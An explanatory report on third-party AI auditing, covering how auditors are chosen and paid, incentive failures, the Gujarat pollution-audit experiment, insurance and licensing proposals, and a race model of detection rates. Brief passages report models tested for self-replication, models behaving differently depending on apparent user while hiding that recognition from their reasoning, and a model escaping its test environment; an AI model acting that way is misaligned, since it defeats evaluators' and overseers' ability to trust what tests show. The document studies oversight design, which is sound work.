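# Third-party AI auditing: how auditors are paid, what rewards good detection, and who checks the auditors

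## What a third-party AI audit is and where its incentives go wrong

A third-party AI audit is an examination of an AI company's models or safety practices by an outside body. This body, the third-party auditor, does not report only to the company. Accountants have long examined company books this way, and testing laboratories have long examined electrical goods, but the practice is new in AI. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes groundwork in US state law.

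Audits exist because developers know far more about their AI systems than the people those systems affect. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so instead of publishing it all, the company shows the material to evaluators and lets them publish evidence and conclusions. The public then has to trust the auditor's judgement instead of the developer's, without seeing most of the information behind it. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the auditor works and what it stands to gain.

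### What counts as an audit

The vocabulary of AI auditing is not settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with contributors from more than twenty organisations, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures properties of an AI system or its maker, and "verification" for confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. An "assessment" involves either or both. An "audit" is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the company meets a standard. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they know audits well and have an interest in the demand for them.

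Other writers define these terms differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for a more punitive check on outcomes, usually after a system's release, and prefers "assurance" for work that also covers the process of building the system. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* uses "third-party AI assessment" as the umbrella term. A reader who sees "audit" in a press release therefore still needs to find out what the auditor did.

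It also matters whom the reviewer reports to. The developer's own staff conduct internal reviews. In a contracted review, outsiders do the work but report only to the developer, as when a company hires a security firm to attack its systems and send the results to its engineers. If the same firm ran the same tests but had to report its findings to a regulator, an insurer or the public, it would be a third-party auditor. The definition does not depend on who pays the auditor, and the developer may well be its source of income.

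Internal reviewers have the best access to the system and usually know it best, but they work for the company they are reviewing. The European think tank interface compares reliance on internal testing to letting developers write and mark their own exams, and points to Enron, Wirecard and Boeing. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow a review or sign off early so that a product can ship, and they do not consider a company's internal audit department independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself. The developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), takes the milder view that outside assessments complement internal ones "where appropriate". Brundage and colleagues differ from the Forum mainly over who decides when an outsider is needed.

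### Governance, empirical and technical audits

*Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 discussion paper by the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, divides audits by method. A governance audit checks whether an organisation has suitable policies and follows them. The auditor reads documents, traces decisions and looks at how people supervise the system. *Holistic AI audits* explains that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo audits of this type. At a frontier developer, a governance auditor might check whether the company ran the tests required by its own policy before releasing a model.

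An empirical audit measures a system's effects on people by comparing its inputs with its outputs. The news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, by comparing its predictions with what defendants did over the following two years, and reported racial bias. This kind of audit needs little cooperation from the developer and can reveal a bad outcome, but it generally can't identify the cause.

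In a technical audit, the auditor may inspect the system's training data and code, examine what the developer optimised it for, or stress-test it to find out what it can do and how it fails. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), a game-theoretic study of how to pay auditors, gives the example of tests that METR, a non-profit evaluator, ran on early versions of GPT-4 and Claude to see whether the models could copy themselves and keep running without human help. The models could not complete the whole plan, but they managed many of the steps. Tests like these overlap with empirical audits because they also compare inputs with outputs, but their purpose is to learn what a model could do before it affects anyone.

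The UK regulators show how the methods fit together using the example of a platform that moderates hate speech with an algorithm. A governance auditor would compare the platform's definition of hate speech with the law and check when a human reviews the algorithm's decisions. An empirical auditor would create fake users, post harmful, harmless and ambiguous messages, and see which ones the system removes. A technical auditor would examine the algorithm's training data and the performance measures the developer chose. A platform with good paperwork can still have a filter that fails, and passing the fake-user test doesn't guarantee that the filter will still work next month.

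### Why technical audits cost the most

Much of the cost of an audit is staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argued to Krywko in September 2026 (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*) that an audit team needs the same roles as the development team, because it can't audit a role it lacks. He also said that even a million documents are useless to an auditor who can't talk to the developer's staff. Developers want to hire the same people who have the skills to do these audits.

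Access is also a burden for both developers and auditors. Most outside evaluators get what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access, which means they send a model questions and read the answers. To learn the worst a model could do, an auditor may need a version without its safety training, the ability to train the model further, or access to its internal calculations. Each of these exposes valuable secrets and requires secure facilities. Even in simple testing, evaluators have run into software faults that appear only after hours of use, limits on how fast they may send questions, and models that the developer updates halfway through, which invalidates the earlier results.

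Audits also need updating, because a new capability can require a new test and old tests become less useful once models have trained on them. In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers to apparent employees of AI laboratories. Krywko quotes the head of Transluce, Jacob Steinhardt, as saying that newer models no longer show in their written reasoning that they have recognised the user. Auditors now have to ask whether a model behaves the same way during a test as it would for a customer.

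Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit, which lasts from a few weeks to a few months and relies heavily on the company's own statements, costs $300,000 to $600,000. An audit in which auditors gather direct evidence over several months costs $1 million or more by their estimate, and continuous access with specialised verification could cost several million a year. They call these loose estimates with very high uncertainty. The figures cover organisational review as well as model testing, so they don't isolate the cost of more thorough testing. Still, it is fairly clear that deeper audits cost more, and the auditor has to fund the extra work.

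Spending more on an audit does not help if it examines the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. Similarly, an auditor who tests only the released product learns nothing about a more capable system that the company uses internally.

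### Who takes part

Any audit regime has four main parties. The developer builds the system and holds the evidence. The auditor examines the system. Governments can set the standards, decide who may audit and punish bad work, or do the testing themselves. The fourth party is everyone who relies on the report: customers, investors, insurers, regulators, and members of the public who may never read it but bear the consequences if it is wrong. In the scheme that Bova et al. study, the government licenses private auditors and every developer must use one. But in practice, at the end of 2025, developers took part voluntarily, under confidential contracts whose terms varied.

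Specialist evaluators doing this work in 2026 include METR, Apollo Research (which concentrates on deception by AI models) and SecureBio (which studies biological risks). They are small organisations in a field that Brundage and colleagues put at perhaps a few hundred full-time employees, with 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo. Governments have their own testers, notably the UK AI Security Institute, with over 100 technical staff, and the smaller US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Large commercial firms are also entering the field. Anthropic lists the consultancy Accenture among its evaluators, alongside METR and SecureBio, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting open AI models.

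Established security assessors also want AI audit work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reasonably asks who audits the AI auditors, though Desai's firm sells the accredited assurance services the article discusses.

### Two clean reports

Suppose two auditors test two similar models for the ability to help with cyberattacks. Auditor A has spent heavily on specialist staff and has built tools to draw out abilities that a model does not readily show. Auditor B runs some standard tests. Neither finds anything, and both truthfully report "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", which Brundage and colleagues offer as a sample conclusion for a limited audit.

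They are not worth the same. What separates them is the detection rate, the probability that an auditor finds unsafe behaviour that is really there. Say that one model in five has the dangerous ability, that A would find it 60% of the time, that B would never find it, and that neither raises false alarms. Write q for the share of dangerous models and d for the detection rate. The chance that a model is dangerous despite a clean report is then

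q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

This comes to about 9% for A's report and 20% for B's, the same as before the audit. For a reader who cannot tell the auditors apart and thinks either equally likely to have written the report, it is about 15%. The one-in-five share is invented for the example. The detection rates of 60% and zero are the values Bova et al. use in their main simulations, and they are also assumptions, not measurements of any real auditor.

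In the terms of that study, A is a high-quality auditor, one that has paid for tools and staff that raise its detection rate, and B is a low-quality one. The auditor's effort is hidden from the people who rely on the report. An auditor who finds a danger can prove its skill by demonstrating the danger, but a clean report doesn't show how hard the auditor looked. If customers and governments cannot distinguish A's clean report from B's, they have no reason to pay more for A's. B keeps the money that A spent on tools and staff, so the market can fill with auditors like B even if no one is dishonest. Bova et al. model this by assuming that high-quality work is less profitable than low-quality work unless someone intervenes.

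Reputation only partly solves this, because an auditor can lose clients only over failures that come to light. Many models that pass a weak audit will cause no visible harm, either because they were safe or because nobody traced the harm back. Fuller reports help somewhat more, since a reader who learns that an auditor had three weeks and black-box access can discount the conclusion. But it is still hard for outsiders to judge an auditor's skill at drawing out a model's hidden abilities.

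The developer can judge an auditor's quality better than a reader of the audit can, because it answers the auditor's questions and can often see the tests as they are run. Bova et al. assume that companies can see an auditor's quality before they decide how safe to be, although the government cannot. A company with something to hide would then know which auditor to prefer. Bova et al. warn that auditors who stop improving their tools can give a "false impression of safety", and compare them to the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007–8.

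That preference becomes dangerous when the auditor has a conflict of interest, meaning that it stands to gain from one answer over another. The conflict usually comes from money. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. A fee does not necessarily make an auditor dependent on its client, and a consultancy of Accenture's size can afford to lose a client. Small assessors often cannot, a concern raised in Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*.

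An auditor who takes no fee may still need the developer's permission to see the next model. Some auditors depend on this access more than others. In the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the research group Redwood writes that losing official ties with developers would be a setback but would not threaten the group's existence. An auditor's beliefs can also raise suspicion. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement active in AI safety.

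Capture is a slower process in which an auditor or regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, and it can happen to people who began with no conflict of interest. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and come to find criticism awkward. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards, also speaking to Krywko, calls such an arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Disclosure rules can reveal a shareholding or a fee, but they do little about friendships.

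### Six questions for any audit regime

Anyone who has to design or judge an audit regime can get a long way by asking the following.

1. Who chooses the auditor? A developer that makes the choice can shop for a lenient one.
2. Who pays? Under an "auditee-pays" arrangement the audited company both chooses and pays its auditor. Philanthropy is the other main source of money today.
3. What does the pay depend on? A fee that stays the same whatever the auditor finds is a start, but the auditor may still be thinking of the next contract.
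4. What may the auditor see, and what may it publish? An auditor with wide access and no right to publish leaves outsiders where they were.
5. How does anyone test the auditor's detection rate? A long run of clean reports is what one would expect from safe models, and equally from an auditor who finds nothing.
6. Who checks the auditor, and what happens to one that does poor work? In 2022 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum found that, outside highly regulated sectors such as health and aviation, auditors could enter the market without any assurance of their quality.

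## Choosing who hires and pays the auditor

In most industries, the company being audited usually pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that they knew of no audit market that worked differently. Anthropic has likewise agreed to pay Accenture for evaluations.

### How the client's money changes the report

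Suppose a developer needs a clean audit before it can release a model, and asks four auditors for proposals. If its engineers can tell which auditor would be the most thorough, and a bad finding could delay the launch by months, the developer has a good reason to hire one of the other three. The strict auditor then loses a client, and will probably realize why, even though nobody has offered a bribe or agreed to lie.

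A lenient auditor can also charge less. If both sides know roughly what the report will say, collecting the evidence is a wasted expense. Duflo and colleagues found this in the market for pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories and auditors told them a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, some auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

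Once hired, the auditor starts to think about the next contract. Much of an AI audit is judgement, such as deciding whether a strange result is a real danger or a fault in the test, and whether a problem belongs in the summary or deep in the report. An auditor that settles every doubt in the client's favour may never write a false sentence, and it may gain a reputation for being easy to work with, which brings in other clients.

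An auditor has more to lose from a harsh report if it also sells consulting to the company it audits. For example, it might risk losing $5 million in fees for advising the company on its computer systems, on top of $500,000 for the audit. The auditor may also have to audit a process that its own consultants designed. In 2003, US financial regulators adopted rules that restricted the other services an auditor could sell to its audit clients and required companies to disclose the ones they bought.

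Some of the bias may be unconscious. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If they are right, changing who pays auditors might help, but threatening to punish them for lying will not help much, because they sincerely believe their own reports.

### The case for letting companies pay

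The main argument for having auditees pay their auditors is speed. A developer can sign a contract with an auditor this month, whereas a levy needs a law and someone to collect it, and a government inspectorate must first recruit inspectors. The arrangement also needs no public budget and puts the cost on the companies that create the risk. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared audit regimes in nine high-risk industries. They consider private auditors likely to be more efficient and flexible than public ones, and necessary wherever the volume of audits is high.

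Reputation may also keep auditors honest, because clients have little reason to buy reports that nobody believes. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They expect reputation to work better where a few large auditors dominate, but add that recent American history shows that even very concentrated markets can fail to produce reliable reports without a regulator.

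Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical goods, is the favourite example of a trusted tester paid by the companies whose products it tests. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the legal scholar Weil (2026) explains that a faulty toaster would usually hurt the person who bought it, so buyers want strict tests and manufacturers have to pay for them. But much of the harm from a frontier AI system would fall on people who never bought it. A bank that uses a model may well insist on a serious audit of whether the model leaks the bank's data, but it has far less reason to pay extra for an audit of whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen.

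### An experiment with pollution auditors

Gujarat has required outside audits of its most polluting factories since 1996. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors, though the rules otherwise looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

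Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this for some of the plants. Their sample was 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
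- A central pool, which the researchers had raised, paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these repeat visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

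Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules to check how honestly the plants' auditors were reporting. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, where they were least likely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the law.

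Under the new rules, that figure fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting better auditors. It was also incomplete, since auditors under the new rules still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, mostly because of lower water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer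 than 10% where the excess was under 50%. The 0.21 estimate is sensitive to a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real.

The researchers tested the changes as a bundle, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Pay for accuracy may have had an effect, because reported pollution jumped when it began at the start of the second year, but only at the plants under the new rules. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomise the timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant that still chooses its auditor can shop around no matter how the auditor is paid, and an auditor with a higher fee and no back-checks can keep the extra money or give some of it back to the plant.

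### From 473 factories to a few AI companies

The finding most likely to apply to AI auditing is that the same auditor writes different reports when it is hired and paid differently. In Gujarat, the reports changed without anyone replacing the auditors or teaching them ethics. It also seems safe to conclude that the fee has to cover the cost of the work, because an auditor that can't afford to run the tests won't run them, whoever appointed it.

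The back-checks are harder to copy in AI auditing. A technician can return to a factory chimney ten days later, measure the same gas with the same instrument, and compare the result with a legal limit. AI auditors have no agreed limit for most dangers, and the developer may have changed the model by the time a second team arrives. Back-checks could still measure what auditors miss, but they would need more preparation than a second visit to a factory.

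Random assignment also suits a market with hundreds of clients and, as in Gujarat, 30 or 40 audit firms. AI has a handful of frontier developers and a few specialist auditors with different skills, so there is little point in choosing at random between a group that studies biological risks and one that studies deception. Stein and colleagues suggest a pool from which someone other than the developer appoints auditors according to their expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. That would make sense for AI, though it also gives the auditor more time to form friendships with the developer's staff.

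Two further differences make the AI case look harder. The Gujarat plants had less than about $2 million of capital each, while a frontier developer is far richer than any specialist auditor and can later offer jobs to the auditor's staff. The plants also cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on a bad report, so better reports on AI companies will change less if companies that fail an audit face no consequences.

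It is unclear whether changing auditors' incentives would also reduce the unconscious bias that Bazerman describes. Gujarat's auditors made up readings, probably deliberately, and largely stopped when their incentives changed. This is weak evidence of how new incentives would affect an honest evaluator who has spent six months with a developer's staff and must judge whether an ambiguous result is worrying.

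### Credit ratings

Credit ratings are in some ways a closer comparison. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating (the "issuer-pays" model). As in AI auditing, the clients are large, the judgement concerns rare events, and a mistake may stay hidden for years.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of whether payment affects judgement. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within a single rating agency that assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors in slices. One team dealt with the business side, and the other monitored the ratings afterwards. The monitoring team was more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. So the agency knew enough to give its customers more accurate ratings than it did.

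Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. That pattern is harder to explain innocently than disagreement alone. But neither study was an experiment, so neither can show what would have happened if the agencies had changed their business model.

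The ratings industry also met the conditions of the reputation argument, since it had a few famous firms whose names were their main asset, but this did not prevent the failures of 2008. The reforms that followed mostly did not change who paid the agencies. New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge upfront, which makes it harder for an issuer to seek several opinions and pay only for the one it likes. US law limited the other services that agencies could sell. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any audit market that had fundamentally changed the auditors' incentives.

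### A simulated evaluator for sale

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to compare the AI industry with and without an evaluator that has a conflict of interest, since that experiment can't be run on the real industry. The model has six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, one evaluator that publishes a leaderboard, a regulator, a media outlet and four kinds of funder. Over 40 monthly rounds, developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product work, while customers and funders respond to the scores. The developers don't know exactly how much each ability counts towards a score.

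In the "evaluator capture" version, the evaluator becomes a company that sells to the developers it ranks. A developer can pay to submit up to ten versions of its model and have only the best score published. Paying developers also get early information about how new tests weight different abilities. Submitting more versions raises the score even if the model is no better, because the best of several noisy results tends to be a lucky one. If σ is the size of the noise, Dave and colleagues approximate the gain from N tries as

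σ√(2 ln N).

For ten tries this gives about 2.1σ, which is higher than the exact figure for normally distributed noise, about 1.5σ. Even 1.5σ is a large advantage for anyone who can afford ten tries. The idea comes from Meta's private testing of 27 model variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before it released Llama 4.

In 30 runs where simple rules made the developers' decisions, selling access made the market slightly more concentrated, but chance could easily explain the difference (p ≈ 0.20). In two runs where language models made the decisions, the market became slightly less concentrated. In both of the language-model runs, the gap between published scores and customer satisfaction also widened by about 0.01, and average spending on safety fell a little. Dave and colleagues say that neither effect on concentration is established, and two runs are too few to establish much about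 the score gap or safety spending.

The simulation also leaves out most of what worries people about auditors. The evaluator never decides to go easy on a client, has no rivals that developers could hire instead, and can't lose its reputation. The researchers chose some settings, including strong early access and no reporting delay, to make the effect easier to see. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about safety auditors, but it points to a problem that can arise even when auditors are honest. If a developer may commission five private audits and publish one, the published audit will look too good even if all five auditors did their best. A regime could deal with this by making developers register each audit before it starts.

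### Who gains from an accurate report?

Alternatives to the auditee-pays model either take the choice of auditor away from the developer or give someone a reason to care whether the report is right, but few do both.

| Model | Who chooses the auditor | Who gains from an accurate report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee-pays | The developer | Customers and the public, who have no say in the contract | Developers can shop for leniency |
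| Central pool or levy | Whoever runs the pool | The auditor, if its pay or next job depends on accuracy | Few qualified auditors to appoint |
| Regulator | The government, which does the work itself | The public, and officials who would take the blame for a disaster | Shortage of staff and skills; capture |
| Philanthropy | Donors, or the auditor itself | Donors who want safer AI | Small budgets and no power to demand access |
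| Licensed private regulators | The developer, from a government list | A private regulator that fears for its licence | The government must be able to spot bad work |
| Insurer | The insurer | The insurer, up to the limit of its capital | Disasters larger than that capital |

If auditors are simply paid from a central pool or levy, they earn the same for a true report as for a false one. This is better than paying them to overlook problems, but it gives them no reason to search more carefully, so the Gujarat study added back-checks and pay for accuracy. Other designs pay a bounty for each danger found or take money back for each one missed.

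The levy need not be large. If ten developers each needed two audits a year at $1 million each, it would have to raise $20 million a year. That price is the low end of the estimate by Brundage and colleagues for an audit with direct evidence. Stein and colleagues recommend funding government testers and outside auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees. Someone would still have to run the pool, and if the companies ran it, they would again be choosing their own auditors, though as a group.

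**Regulator.** The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wants the US government to test every covered developer's models and inspect its safety practices from the outset. Accredited private verifiers might supplement this work later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Because the government pays its inspectors, they don't need repeat business from the developer.

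Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing themselves when the information is sensitive, checking is expensive, the risks are uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In civil aviation, officials help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only oversee the auditors. By this logic, governments should run the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could handle much of the rest under supervision. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this work.

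Their study describes how governments have divided the work but doesn't measure which division produces better audits. Gujarat is also a reason for caution, because its High Court introduced private auditors to make up for the perceived failure of government inspections.

**Philanthropy.** Donors can fund work that no developer would buy and no government has yet funded, but the amounts are modest. AVERI, a non-profit institute founded by Miles Brundage that campaigns for audits of frontier AI, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The full sum would provide $6.5 million a year, enough for six or seven audits at the same $1 million each if AVERI spent it on nothing else.

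Donors also have interests. AVERI's donors include the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI risks, and current and former employees of frontier AI companies. None of them obviously gains from a wrong audit finding about a particular model, but an insurer benefits if audits become routine.

**Licensed private regulators.** *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments decide what outcomes they want and license private firms to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these firms, and could switch between them. The private regulators would write rules, run tests and, where the government authorised it, collect fines. Clark works at Anthropic, which would have to hire a private regulator under this proposal.

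In Hadfield and Clark's biological weapons example, the government would announce a deadline for every frontier developer to have a contract with a licensed testing firm. A panel of experts would then judge whether each firm's methods justify high confidence that a model would not help an attacker make a biological weapon. Firms that fell short could lose their licences. To make the threat of losing a licence believable, the government would need several competing firms, and might limit each firm's market share.

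Hadfield and Clark favour private regulators because they think governments are bad at inventing testing technology and that a guaranteed market would attract investment and engineers. They expect these regulators to compete on cost and efficiency rather than quality, since all of them must meet the government's standard to keep their licences.

This depends on the government noticing when a firm falls below the standard. It could count accidents for self-driving cars, another of their examples, but it has no similar measure for disasters that have not happened yet, so competition on cost could favour careless testing firms for years. Weil makes the related objection that a government with enough expertise to police the private regulators would have much less need of them. He overstates this a little, because checking samples of a few firms' work takes fewer people than examining every developer,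 though those people would have to be just as skilled.

Recent US proposals call such firms independent verification organizations, or IVOs. Fathom, a leading backer of the idea, wants verification to be mandatory for catastrophic risks, but concedes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that a competitive marketplace of IVOs fits voluntary checks more naturally than mandatory ones.

### Making an insurer the verifier

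Weil would replace company-chosen auditors with compulsory liability insurance. Each frontier developer would have to insure against the harm it causes to others, and the insurer would examine the developer before setting a price. An insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay the claims, and one that overestimates it loses the customer to a rival. The insurer could hire the same specialists that the developer would have hired, but they would answer to a company that loses money if they are wrong.

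He points out that UL began this way. Fire insurers backed it in 1894 because they were paying for buildings that faulty wiring burned down. Car insurers in the United States still fund crash-test ratings for the same reason. The government would only need to set the minimum cover and check that insurers can pay, without judging which models are safe.

But insurance can also make people careless, since someone else will pay for the damage. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) counts insurance as successful regulation only if the insurer's efforts to prevent harm outweigh this effect. Insurers can inspect customers' work, make them bear part of each loss, and refuse cover to anyone who ignores their conditions. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also lists cases where insurers did none of this well. Some underpriced their policies to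 win market share, and others encouraged box-ticking or helped customers hide information.

Those cases count against Weil's confidence in competition. Trout would minimise competition by having one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, cover a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He would also bar developers from using a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the company it insures. In a mutual, each developer would have a financial reason to want the others examined properly, but the mutual would still have to be strict with its few owners.

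Insurers normally estimate future losses from past ones, and AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* identifies the lack of loss data as the main obstacle to insuring AI. A LawAI post by an employee of the same AI insurer notes that some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes a federal database of AI incidents to supply some of the missing data.

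Weil replies that insurers have covered new risks before, including satellites before any record of satellite losses existed and nuclear reactors before one had melted down. An unsure insurer can charge more, which would reward developers for making their systems easier to examine. This is a fair answer for moderate losses but less convincing for catastrophes, where an insurer could charge the wrong price for decades without finding out.

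**An AI insurer may have too few customers.** *Investigating an insurance-for-AI startup* uses a simple example to show why insurers need many policies. Suppose each policy costs £100 and carries a 10% chance of a £600 claim. The insurer expects to make £40 on each. With only ten policies and no reserves, two claims would bankrupt it, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. With 100 policies, it would take 17 claims to bankrupt it, and the chance falls to about 2%. (The post gives 0.2%, which is the chance of 20 or more claims.) A mutual for frontier developers might have only six customers, and their failures may not be independent if they use similar methods.

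The hardest problem is that an insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of an AI disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but an insurer with $10 billion of capital has an expected loss of only $10 million a year, or 1% of the expected harm. Any disaster much larger than the insurer's capital gives the same kind of result. The insurer therefore has little reason to pay for tests that would detect the risk of such a disaster, and the premium will hardly reflect that risk.

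Weil accepts that, for the most extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor would. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the dangers that the premium doesn't cover. He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and containment, make catastrophes less likely too. This is plausible for a model that escapes its test environment, but less so for one that could help design a pathogen, because the insurer would see no sign of that danger in everyday claims.

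Several proposals would make more money available to cover large losses. One is shared residual liability, under which every frontier developer helps pay for a catastrophe that any of them causes. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would give competitors a reason to monitor each other. They have the expertise to do so, but they may not want to share confidential information. CSIS suggests a federal backstop for losses that the private market can't cover. The existing US backstop for terrorism caps total payouts at $100 billion a year, far less than the $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States, according to an estimate cited by Weil.

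AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which would pass extreme risks on to investors. Each developer would pay investors a rate that depended partly on its score on an independent safety index, so safer companies would pay less. Developers would therefore have a direct financial interest in who compiled the index.

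## How much detection it takes to change what companies do

An audit can make AI development safer even if the auditor finds nothing, because a company that expects an auditor to catch it has less reason to skip safety work. How well this deterrence works depends on the detection rate. Bova et al. model this as a game in which two AI companies race for a prize and an auditor may catch a company that skips safety work. The game shows what the necessary detection rate depends on, but a regulator can't use it to set that rate because Bova et al. chose the numbers for illustration.

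### The race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the original race model. A company that works safely needs W steps to finish and pays a safety cost c at each step. A company that skips safety work avoids the cost and moves s times as fast, but runs a risk r of a disaster that makes it lose all its winnings. The first to finish takes a prize B, and two companies moving at the same speed are equally likely to win. Payoffs are averaged per step, so the prize matters relative to the length of a safe race, B/W.

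Bova et al. add an auditor with detection rate d. A caught company has to slow down to a fraction φ of the safe speed. In their main example φ is 0.5, so a caught company moves half as fast as a safe rival and still has a one-in-three chance of winning.

The companies try things and copy competitors who do better, rather than working out the best strategy in advance. This is the usual assumption in evolutionary game theory. Companies that learn this way tend to settle on whichever strategy earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals.

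### The dilemma zone

Take the race without an auditor, and ignore the safety cost, which is small next to the prize. Two safe companies each earn half of B/W on average. Two unsafe companies finish s times sooner but keep the prize only if they avoid disaster, so each earns (1 − r)s times that half. Both companies therefore do better under safety when (1 − r)s is less than 1, or

r > 1 − 1/s.

Each company still has a reason to defect. An unsafe company facing a safe one wins the race and earns (1 − r)s × B/W, while its rival gets nothing. Against an even mix of rivals, safety earns more only if 1/2 is greater than (1 − r)s + (1 − r)s/2, which gives

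r > 1 − 1/(3s).

The dilemma zone lies between these two values, where the companies would be better off if both were safe but competition makes them unsafe. If skipping safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the zone runs from a risk of 0.33 to 0.78. Companies choose safety out of self-interest when the risk is above 0.78. When it is below 0.33, unsafe development gives the companies a higher total payoff, and Bova et al. treat that total as society's preference.

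The zone widens as more teams compete, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team that outruns the rest. For N teams, Han and colleagues replace the 3 in the upper limit with N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), which is 3 for two teams and about 11.4 for five. With five teams, the zone extends to a risk of 0.94.

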